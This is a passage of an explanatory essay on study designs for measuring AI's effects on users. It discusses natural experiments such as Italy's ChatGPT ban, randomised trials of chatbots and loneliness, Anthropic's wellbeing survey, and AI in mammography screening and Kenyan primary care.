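Sometimes a company releases a product in one place before another. Researchers can then compare how much outcomes changed in each, a method called difference-in-differences. Imagine two colleges, one of which gets a new app in the autumn. The share of its students with depression goes from 25% to 29%, while at the college still waiting it goes from 20% to 22%:

effect = (29 − 25) − (22 − 20) = 2 percentage points

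Subtracting each college's starting level removes lasting differences between them, and subtracting the second college's change removes changes that affected students everywhere. The remainder is the effect of the app if, without it, both colleges would have changed by the same number of percentage points. This parallel-trends assumption is fragile. If depression was instead growing everywhere by a tenth of its starting level, the first college would have reached 27.5% without the app, and the app's effect was 1.5 points instead of 2.

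Braghieri and colleagues applied the method to Facebook, which opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it opened to the general public in September 2006. They combined the dates it arrived at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey. After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations. They equate this to a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%.

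In *thefacebook and mental health trends*, Eckles (2023), who had previously worked for Facebook, took the study seriously but was not convinced. Eckles pointed out that Facebook started at elite universities and reached many community colleges last. Students at the first group of colleges already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, by roughly as much as the effect the study reported. That gap leaves little reason to expect that mental health in the different groups would have followed the same trend without Facebook. When the first group is excluded, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD with a standard error of 0.040, which is too imprecise to exclude zero.

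The researchers replied that leaving out the first group would understate the harm, because its students had used Facebook longest and were the most vulnerable. They had also found no sign that the colleges were diverging before Facebook arrived, although Eckles thought the margins of error were wide enough to hide considerable divergence. A separate comparison, between students at the same college with different lengths of exposure, also suggested harm and did not assume that colleges followed parallel trends. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that early Facebook did some harm to students' mental health, but the estimate of 0.085 could be far from the true effect.

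ChatGPT offered no such opportunity, because most of the world could sign up from the first day. But companies still release some new features to certain countries or customers first. Researchers can use such a release if its order is unrelated to how people are faring. A company that starts where demand is strongest will create the same problem as Facebook did.

### Bans and outages

A sudden loss of access can help isolate an AI's effect, just as a rollout can. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data, and Italians lost access to it for four weeks. They had not chosen to stop using it, and people in neighbouring countries carried on as before. Several groups of researchers saw this as a natural experiment, an event that divides people into groups almost at random.

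*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50% in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered. The study used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries.

They later replaced that version with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. Instead of the large fall, it found no significant overall effect on how much people produced, although they closed fewer of the reported problems in their projects. Less experienced users became slightly more productive without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The paper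 counted users as less experienced if they had opened their GitHub account in 2017 or later, which is a rough guide at best.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) argued that four days was too short, since software takes weeks to design, write and test. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%. Productivity fell most among the least experienced developers, the opposite of the earlier result.

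The 6.4% drop is an average over all active Italian users of GitHub, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If 30% had been using it, their output must have fallen by about 21% on average. That is surprisingly large, because other AI tools, including GitHub's own Copilot, still worked. Some Italians also got round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in searches for software that disguises a user's location, but Bonabi and colleagues checked for such workarounds and concluded that they made little difference.

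Studies of the same ban have therefore estimated a halving of output, no overall change and a modest loss. The ban was as good a natural experiment as researchers could hope for, but they still had to choose which countries to compare, how many days to include and what to count as output. Until analyses with different choices agree, none of these estimates deserves much confidence. They also measure activity on a website, which is at best a proxy for how well the programmers or anyone else fared.

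Outages allow the same kind of comparison over hours instead of weeks. Researchers could use them to see whether office workers finish fewer tasks when an assistant fails, but outages are too short to affect anyone's health. Researchers also have to check when outages happen, because if servers fail on the busiest working days, those days differ from others for reasons besides the missing assistant.

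### Negative controls

All of these designs rest on an assumption that nobody can verify directly. Researchers can test whether it has failed with a negative control, which means repeating the analysis where the AI cannot have had an effect. If an effect still appears, something else is causing it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis with two false start dates for the ban, one a week before it really began and one in the week before Easter 2022, when ChatGPT did not exist. Both tests gave small and mostly statistically insignificant results, so an ordinary pre-Easter slowdown probably doesn't explain their 2023 result.

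Another version uses an outcome that the AI could not have changed. Suppose that people who use a health chatbot have 10% fewer emergency admissions than people who don't. If they also have 10% fewer admissions for injuries as passengers in car crashes, they probably live safer or healthier lives, and the chatbot probably explains little of the difference in emergency admissions. Braghieri and colleagues did a similar check. After Facebook arrived, students changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank but not about their peers' use of other drugs. That fits what students posted at the time, whereas a general shift in how they answered surveys should have affected both beliefs.

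The control outcome has to be subject to the same biases as the outcome being studied. Comparing crash injuries would show whether chatbot users were more cautious people, but not whether they had started using the chatbot because they were already ill. Passing the check is therefore only mild support for a study, although failing it is strong evidence against one.

### When other people's use changes the result

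Even a perfect randomised trial can mislead if one person's use affects another. Take again the 100 people applying for ten jobs, and suppose that the jobs are equally good and that chance gives 50 of the applicants an AI to improve their letters:

| | Applicants | Jobs won | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the AI | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Half have it: users | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| Half have it: non-users | 50 | 3 | 6% |
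| Everybody has it | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The trial would show that the AI raises an applicant's chances by eight percentage points, which is true only while other applicants don't have it. Applicants as a group would gain nothing, because the users' success rate would rise from 10% to 14% while the non-users' rate fell from 10% to 6%. The control group would no longer show what would have happened without the AI, because users would have taken some of the jobs its members would otherwise have got. Once everybody had the tool, the users' advantage would disappear. Better letters could still bring a real gain if they helped employers pick more suitable people, but success rates would not reveal it.

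To test whether AI helps some jobseekers by displacing others, researchers can randomise whole towns instead of individuals. They offer the AI to nobody in some towns, to half the jobseekers in others, and to everyone in the rest. If non-users in the half-and-half towns find work less often than jobseekers in the towns without AI, some of the jobs that users got would otherwise have gone to non-users. The towns need to be far enough apart that their residents don't compete for the same jobs, and a study needs many towns because each counts as little more than a single participant.

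Facebook's spread across colleges, though not planned as a study, let Braghieri and colleagues measure what happened when nearly a whole community joined. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile. The health survey did not record who had an account, so the estimate includes students who stayed off Facebook while their friends used it to arrange parties. A trial that pays a few scattered individuals to leave would miss most of these community-wide effects.

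A trial can miss spillover benefits as well as harms. In the deactivation trial, some participants asked relatives and colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. The people they asked may have enjoyed the company or resented the interruption, but the trial surveyed only the participants.

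## What do wellbeing measures show about people who use AI assistants?

In the largest trial so far, adults who agreed to have a personal conversation with a chatbot every day became lonelier. In another trial, ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, but their mood changed little. Both results come from questionnaires, and their meaning depends on what the questionnaires measure and what the comparison group was doing.

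### What the questionnaires measure

The simplest way to measure overall wellbeing is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives these days, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). Answers change after large events such as unemployment or divorce. They are less useful for detecting small or recent changes, because people are judging their whole lives and can only answer in whole numbers. Someone whose satisfaction rises from 7.1 to 7.4 will probably answer 7 both times.

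Mood questions cover a shorter period, such as the past day or the present moment. Answers can change within minutes of a pleasant conversation, but they also change after a bad night's sleep or at the start of the weekend. Researchers reduce this noise by sending people a short survey every day and averaging the answers. For more serious distress, they use medical screening questions. The PHQ-2 for depression and the GAD-2 for anxiety each have two questions and a total score from 0 to 6, and a score of 3 or more suggests that someone may need a proper assessment. These questions are good for spotting people who are getting ill, but they barely distinguish a contented person from a very happy one.

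Researchers can ask directly how often someone feels lonely, but some people are embarrassed to admit it. The UCLA Loneliness Scale mostly avoids the word and asks about experiences such as feeling left out or having no one to turn to. The full version has 20 questions and a common short version has eight. Longer scales are also less noisy, which matters when effects are small. If a measure's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people, then:

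measured effect in SD = true effect in SD × √reliability

A true effect of 0.10 standard deviations (SD) would measure about 0.095 SD on a scale with a reliability of 0.9, but 0.077 SD on a single question with a reliability of 0.6. A trial using the single question would need about one and a half times as many participants to detect the effect as a trial using the scale.

Loneliness scales were not designed with chatbots in mind, so chatbot users' answers can be hard to interpret. For example, the UCLA Loneliness Scale includes a question about whether people can find companionship when they want it. Someone who starts talking to a companion app every night might now answer yes, even though they see no more people than before. Some researchers therefore also ask how many people participants met or how often they ate dinner alone.

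Measures of competence and autonomy come mostly from self-determination theory, a psychological theory that people need to feel capable, to feel that their actions are their own choice, and to feel close to others. An AI could raise or lower a person's sense of competence. A shopkeeper who builds her own website with an AI's help may feel more capable, while a translator who watches an AI do his job in seconds may feel less so.

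The translator's case also shows that people's answers can change when the thing they describe has not. He may translate as well as ever but now compare himself with a machine. People may also report lower life satisfaction if the survey has just asked about their loneliness, or higher life satisfaction in June than in January. People who score very badly in a first survey tend to score better in the second, because some of them first answered on an unusually bad day (regression to the mean). A randomised control group that answers the same questions at the same times removes most of these problems, because those problems affect both groups equally.

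### Four weeks of short conversations

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned each participant to discuss a personal topic each day (such as what they were grateful for), an impersonal one (such as the history of technology) or anything they liked.

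On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start, but they also socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to chatbots, because everyone in the trial used one. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the change of season could have caused both.

The differences between the assigned groups were very small, none larger than about 0.05 SD. People who used either voice were less lonely than people who typed, and people given personal topics were lonelier than people who could talk about anything. These differences are also less reliable than random assignment would suggest, because the researchers compared people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, and the voices themselves led people to spend longer. People spent about six minutes a day with the expressive voice and just over four by text, so a comparison at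 six minutes a day matches typical users of the expressive voice with unusually keen users of text.

The trial's best-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less and showed more signs of emotional dependence on it. Participants chose how much extra time to spend, so the extra use may not have caused these outcomes. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore talked to ChatGPT more.

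### One session of advice

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether advice from a chatbot improves people's lives (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). They recruited 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population. Most talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, about their health, career or relationships. The control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

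When asked later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. Even among those who had rated their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice.

The researchers measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires on mood, life satisfaction, depression, anxiety and other subjects into one score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to where each had started. This is roughly 0.09 standard deviations, since scores of this type usually have a standard deviation near 1. By the second survey, the advice group was 0.02 lower, with a 95% range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. This range rules out all but a very small lasting benefit from discussing a problem rather than a hobby.

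Both groups talked to the chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. If chats about hobbies and chats about a failing marriage helped people equally, the difference between the groups would still be zero. But wellbeing in both groups had returned to roughly its starting level after two to three weeks, which makes a large benefit unlikely.

People in the trial who followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who didn't, and their wellbeing improved more. The same was true of people in the control group who followed suggestions about hobbies. A likelier explanation than the advice itself is that people who are ready to make a change, or who like to give positive answers, tend to report both following suggestions and benefiting from them. Without the control group, a company could easily have presented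 these results as proof that its advice works.

The control group also helps prevent false alarms. Between 6% and 8% of participants moved from a normal score to one suggesting possible depression or anxiety, or had a clear worsening of symptoms. Without a comparison, this might have looked like evidence that chatbots make some people ill, but the rates were very similar whichever conversation people had. These rates provide little evidence about risks to vulnerable users, however, because the researchers did not recruit people in treatment and a filter blocked potentially harmful replies, which about 1% of participants would otherwise have seen.

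Participants whose chatbot had access to their personal details and survey answers followed its advice a little more often than people who received less personalised advice (77.7% against 73.6%), and scored 0.05 higher on wellbeing at follow-up. But they did no better than the hobby group.

### A chatbot, a fellow student or a journal

A trial by Li and colleagues compared a chatbot with the human company it might replace. The participants were first-semester students at a Canadian university, a time when many people know nobody nearby. According to a summary by Metko in the newsletter BrainPost, some students exchanged daily messages with Sam, a chatbot designed to behave like an ideal supportive friend. Others messaged a fellow student, and the rest kept a journal. All three groups used the chat platform Discord for 14 days.

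Only the students with a human partner became less lonely. The chatbot group ended the trial as lonely as the students who had written one sentence a day in a journal, according to PsyPost. But negative moods lifted immediately after conversations with the chatbot, much as they did after conversations with a person. If the researchers had measured only mood after each chat, they would have concluded that the chatbot and the human partner worked about equally well.

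UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam even expressed more empathy than the human partners. Li suggests that people may also need to give support, which students did more often with a human partner than with Sam. That is plausible, but Metko mentions a simpler possibility, which is that the human pairs met in person at the start of the study. Meeting one real person on campus may have mattered more than anything in the messages. The trial is therefore better evidence that Sam did little for loneliness than it is that texting a stranger would help a lot.

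Studies of apps built for companionship have found more favourable results. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2026), talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person. In a further study, the companion reduced loneliness over a week. User reviews of companion apps also often suggested relief from loneliness, although reviewers are not typical users.

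These results can be reconciled with Li's trial. Feeling less lonely around the time of a conversation is similar to the lift in mood after talking to Sam, and a person can feel this every evening for two weeks and still feel lonely at the end. Someone who wants company at 3 a.m. may still reasonably value that temporary relief. Chatbots built to treat depression or anxiety are a separate case because they aim to change symptoms rather than provide company. Luettgau and colleagues note that researchers have tested many of these chatbots but have not agreed on how well they work in the long term.

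### Daily personal conversations in France

The largest trial is Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), the researchers asked half of the 12,365 French adults in the trial to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual, so unlike Fang's or Luettgau's trial, this one compares chatbot conversations with ordinary life.

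People in the chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives. They also reported more depressive feelings and ate dinner alone more often. Dinners are easier to remember accurately than feelings and less open to interpretation. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the pre-analysis plan written in January 2026, had already committed the researchers to examining real-life interactions as well as loneliness, so they are unlikely to have picked out the dinners afterwards because the result was striking.

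With about 6,000 people in each group, the trial would reliably detect a difference of 0.05 SD, or 0.1 points on a life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2, so a statistically significant harm could still be small for a typical participant. However, some people in the chatbot group probably skipped the conversations, and some in the control group probably had such conversations anyway, which would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of having them.

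### Two weeks without AI

Participants in the deactivation trial described in the previous section mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversation topics. If AI affects the loneliness of people like these, it probably does so in some way other than replacing a friend.

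Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks than in the group that gave it up for one day. A fall of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

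This is probably because people asked other people instead. Participants in the two-week group reported more social support and more in-person interactions, and the gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. In written answers, 7.7% described asking people instead of an AI, and 18.8% described seeking out more conversation in general. Still, 42.3% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

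Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing, but the trial was too small to distinguish no change from a modest benefit. Two weeks after the trial, when participants could use AI again, mood was an estimated 0.08 SD better, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.07 SD worse to 0.22 SD better.

At that point the two-week group was still less lonely, now by 0.16 SD. Its members also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 SD each, although neither difference had been significant when the abstinence ended. Perhaps people gained confidence from managing without AI, but another trial needs to confirm these two differences because they appeared only at follow-up, when only about 70% of the original participants answered the survey.

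Before the trial, Zhao and colleagues calculated that they needed 625 people to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. Surveying everyone several times made the estimates more precise than that calculation implied, but 0.10 SD was still near the limit of what they could detect. Significant results near that limit tend to overstate the true effect, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance.

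### Expectations and payment

Participants in these trials know which group they are in, because there is no placebo for giving up ChatGPT. They may therefore give the answers they think the researchers expect (a demand effect). A control group does not remove this problem unless both groups have the same expectations.

Self-reports of AI use in the deactivation trial may be unreliable. Two weeks after the trial ended, people in the two-week group reported using AI much less than the control group did, by 0.43 SD. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages or time. This discrepancy could arise because these participants were unusual, or because their records did not cover other AI products. It could also arise if people who had been paid to stop using AI felt they ought to say they were using less of it.

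If participants were trying to please the researchers, they should also have reported better moods, and they did not. They could have guessed that the study was about loneliness in particular, because the daily surveys asked how many people they had met, but both groups received those surveys. Demand effects could explain some of the 0.10 SD, but they don't obviously explain the whole pattern of results.

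The two-week group's much larger bonus of $80 probably didn't make anyone less lonely, but it could have cheered them up. If so, the money may have hidden a slight drop in mood from losing a useful assistant. Researchers could test this by paying some of the control group the full $80 for one day.

It is harder to tell which way expectations would have biased the answers in the French trial. If participants expected AI to relieve loneliness, they should have reported feeling better, and the true harm would be larger than the estimate. But if they shared the pessimism that Pew found among Americans, being asked to talk to a chatbot every day might have led them to look for signs of loneliness.

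The assignment also combined using a chatbot with talking about oneself every day, and dwelling on personal problems may be unpleasant with or without an AI. In Fang's trial, people given personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could choose any topic, and in Luettgau's, a personal conversation left people feeling worse than one about hobbies. A third group in France that wrote about personal matters in a diary, as Li's students did in their journals, would have helped to separate the effect of the chatbot from that of introspection. But introspection by itself seems unlikely to lead people to eat dinner alone more often.

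### Surveys of people who already use AI

Randomized trials last weeks, and few people would agree to have their AI use assigned at random for a year. Surveys can follow people for longer, but they are subject to selection bias. Folk and Dunn's *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?* (2026) examined the relationship in both directions. The results differed between two measures of loneliness, so seeing only one could mislead a reader about how settled the question is. Zhao and colleagues cite the study as an example of observational work that cannot separate AI's effects from existing differences in people's social lives.

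In December 2026 Anthropic published a larger survey of its own users, *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026). It measured life satisfaction, sense of capability, self-knowledge and relationships, and matched the answers to records of how people used Claude. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 2,192 people answered in March and 624 of them answered again in September. In March, just under 70% said their lives were going well or very well, which is close to the figure for the general public.

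The time people spent on Claude.ai had almost no relationship to any of the four measures, even among the heaviest users. Use could still affect them, because selection bias can hide a real effect. If unhappy people use Claude more and it makes them happier, the two tendencies could cancel out and leave no correlation.

How people used Claude was more closely related to their wellbeing than how long they used it. Those who described their use as deliberate rather than habitual scored higher on all four measures, with correlations from 0.17 for life satisfaction to 0.36 for self-knowledge. Correlations of this size correspond to about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction and 13% in self-knowledge. Part of the relationship may come from the method, because people rated their wellbeing and self-control in the same survey, and anyone inclined to see themselves favourably would score well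 on both. Time spent came from Anthropic's records, so this bias could not affect it.

Over the six months, average capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, while the other three measures barely changed. If the standard deviation was around 0.6 points, capability fell by about 0.15 standard deviations. Faisal reports a drop of 0.27 points among users aged 18 to 24, but *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), gives this as the change on a single question, about building new skills and knowledge.

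According to 凤凰网, people in Anthropic's data whose use of Claude increased over the six months reported a slight rise in capability. This fall in scores therefore doesn't fit well with the deactivation trial, in which people felt more competent some weeks after a break from AI. Anthropic also points out that many young people start a course or a job in September, when anyone might feel less capable. A comparison group of young people who didn't use AI would have shown whether their scores fell as well.

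People's accounts of their skills were more positive than the scores. *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that 80% of those interviewed about their skills said they had improved one or learned a new one, but 69% of the new skills involved relying on AI. Someone who can now build an app, but only with Claude, could sincerely answer yes or no when asked if they have become more capable. Surveys could avoid this ambiguity by asking separately what people can do with AI and without it.

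The survey has other weaknesses. Only 28% of the original group answered in September, compared with about 95% in Luettgau's trial. Anthropic also wrote its own questions instead of using established scales, which would have allowed a direct comparison with the trials. Faisal quotes Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, who thought using established scales would have been fairly easy. Anthropic was also studying its own product, although it did publish an unfavorable result, the fall in capability.

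Faisal contrasts the survey, which suggests that AI users are doing about as well as everyone else, with a Harvard-led study published in January, which found that daily AI users were 30% more likely to experience moderate depression. Both results could be accurate because the studies covered different users and different outcomes, but neither study can show how AI affected its users.

### What each trial can answer

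The five main trials differ so much in design that averaging their results would be meaningless:

| Trial | What people did | What the comparison group did | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Used ChatGPT for at least 5 minutes a day | Used a different version or discussed other topics | 4 weeks | Differences in loneliness of about 0.05 SD or less |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o | Discussed hobbies with GPT-4o | 20 minutes, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | No lasting difference in wellbeing |
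| Li's student trial | Messaged a supportive chatbot daily | Messaged a student or kept a journal | 2 weeks | Chatbot group as lonely as journal group |
| Fréget and colleagues | Had a personal conversation with AI daily | Carried on as usual | 4 weeks | Lonelier and less satisfied with life |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up AI assistants for 2 weeks | Gave them up for 1 day | 2 weeks, follow-up after 2 more | 0.10 SD less lonely, no significant change in mood |

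The French trial is the most relevant to a health service considering recommending chatbots to the public as a cure for loneliness, and it is a good reason not to. It is less informative about people who already choose to confide in a chatbot, because the researchers assigned the conversations to a broad sample of adults, many of whom would never have started them on their own. A housebound widower who seeks out a companion app may benefit from it even if the average French adult does not.

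Luettgau's trial is relevant to someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot for advice about a difficult boss. One conversation is unlikely to change that person's general wellbeing much within a few weeks, but that is a demanding standard, and a friend's advice might not meet it either. The chatbot's advice could still solve the problem with the boss, and this might not show up in any of the trial's ten questionnaires.

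The American deactivation trial most directly tests how AI affects its existing users, because it removed everything they used AI for at once. Its finding on loneliness points in the same direction as the French trial's: loneliness fell when people gave up mostly practical conversations with AI, and rose when the French trial added personal ones. The agreement makes both findings somewhat more credible because the trials have different flaws. The American trial paid a large bonus for abstaining and the French trial made discussing one's feelings a daily chore, so neither flaw can explain both results.

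Even so, the deactivation result does not show whether AI is worth having. The trial found no significant change in how long people worked, but it did not measure how much they got done, what they learned or what they would have paid to get their assistant back. A person might reasonably accept being 0.10 SD lonelier in return for finishing work earlier, or might regret the trade once they noticed it.

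All of these trials were also short. If an AI helps someone change careers, their life satisfaction may not rise for a year, and if it slowly replaces the small favours that keep a friendship going, the loss may take just as long to appear. In the deactivation trial, loneliness fell most among people with the oldest ChatGPT accounts, while the time they spent on it each day made no difference. That fits a slow effect, although early adopters may differ from later ones in many other ways.

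## What do health and accident records show?

Most of the trials in the previous section relied on questionnaires, and people can change their answers to please a researcher. Wanting to please a researcher is much less likely to affect whether someone dies, gets cancer or crashes a car. Someone other than the AI company also usually keeps the records of these events, such as death certificates, pathology results and police reports.

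Health and accident records are incomplete. Police never hear about many crashes, and a hospital that searches harder for cancer will record more of it even if no more people are ill. An AI that affects how many cases are reported or detected can therefore change the recorded total without changing anyone's health.

The bigger problem is that serious events are rare. Chance typically shifts a count of independent events by about its square root, so a region with 100 expected deaths will often record 90 or 110. With 10,000 expected deaths, the variation is about 100, or 1%. Precision therefore depends more on the number of events than on the number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction, a trial needs about 1,500 events in its comparison group. If 2% of people have the event, that requires about 150,000 participants in total.

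### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

Medical researchers often avoid waiting for data on survival or health by measuring a stand-in, such as a laboratory value, called a surrogate endpoint. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known example of how surrogate endpoints can mislead.

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, and those who have them often are more likely to die suddenly. A trial called CAST, which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, it randomly assigned 1,498 heart attack survivors with at least six extra beats an hour to flecainide, encainide or a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but more people died on them than on the placebo, and the researchers stopped the treatment in 1989. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*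 adds that a follow-up trial of a third drug ended in 1992 for a similar reason.

A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, shows how easily researchers can overlook such a result. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients examined in the sixth week had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. By then, 9 of the original 48 lorcainide patients and 1 of the 47 on placebo had died, so the rhythm comparison could not include them. The researchers still called lorcainide an effective anti-arrhythmic agent and noted that they had not designed the trial to study survival.

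A surrogate can fail because it is only a sign of the underlying disease. Suppressing extra heartbeats, for example, does not repair a scarred heart. A surrogate can also fail because it misses another effect of the treatment. The drugs that suppressed extra beats could themselves trigger fatal rhythms. Surrogates can also make a treatment look worse than it is. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* attributes the wide use of beta-blockers for heart failure to unexpected trial results.

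Some cardiologists think doctors generalized too far from CAST. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the trial's result to other drugs and other kinds of heart disease without relevant data. If so, researchers need to check a surrogate against real outcomes for each treatment and group of patients.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

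In the largest randomised trial of AI in screening so far, the AI clearly improved a surrogate outcome but only possibly improved a more important one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and helped them find suspicious areas.

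The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Its best-known result is sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the published rates imply these numbers of cancers:

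| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because participants were assigned at random, both groups should have started with similar numbers of tumours, so most of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening or not at all. Finding a dangerous cancer two years earlier can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused symptoms (overdiagnosis) leads to unnecessary treatment.

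Sensitivity counts both as successes. Even if the AI had prevented no interval cancers, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78.4%. The number of interval cancers is a more direct measure of benefit because it counts the cancers that screening failed to catch in time, which women often discover themselves as lumps.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Confirming a true 12% reduction would require a study of more than a million women. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), and the gain in sensitivity appeared for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which are more likely to be harmless.

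Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI was not much worse, allowing up to 20% more interval cancers, and the AI stayed within that limit. Because it also reduced radiologists' workload, it benefits a health service with too few radiologists, even if no woman's health improves. But interval cancers are a surrogate measure for deaths from breast cancer. The first women joined in April 2021 and the result appeared in January 2026. Any effect on deaths would take years longer to measure.

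### AI Consult in Nairobi

The Kenyan trial described in the first section tested AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o by Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), had suggested that the tool prevented many mistakes. It compared nearly 40,000 visits after Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. Doctors graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

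Judging from the published figures, doctors found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those in the group without AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the calls reached fewer than 40% of patients. Most of the errors apparently did not affect how people felt a week later, presumably because most coughs and fevers clear up anyway.

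The doctors could also judge only what was in the notes, which the AI had checked too. A clinician who had always asked about allergies might only have started writing the answer down. When GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded the visits, its grades showed larger improvements than the doctors' did, including 22% fewer treatment errors. This difference is a reason to be cautious about using one AI to judge the benefits of another.

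The later trial measured real outcomes, but its results are harder to interpret than its size suggests. Agweyu and colleagues found slightly more treatment failures with AI in the raw figures but fewer after adjustment, with a margin of error that included no effect. Adjustment could reverse the result because the share of patients who saw a clinician with AI varied widely between clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with AI and 24 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. The raw comparison therefore partly reflected differences between clinics. The adjusted estimate is more believable, especially since the results favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. But the trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians, which leaves much more to chance than randomly assigning 9,000 patients would.

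There are several possible reasons why better treatment plans did not clearly lead to better health:

- The trial was too small. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.
- Clinicians often ignored the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5%. In the earlier study, Penda had coached clinicians and shown them how they compared with colleagues, whereas the trial added no such incentives.
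- The outcome may have missed the main benefits. NPR describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. The AI prompted the clinician to check his heart, and she heard the sign of a congenital defect. If she had sent him home, his cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days, and the trial's main measure would have counted the visit as a success.

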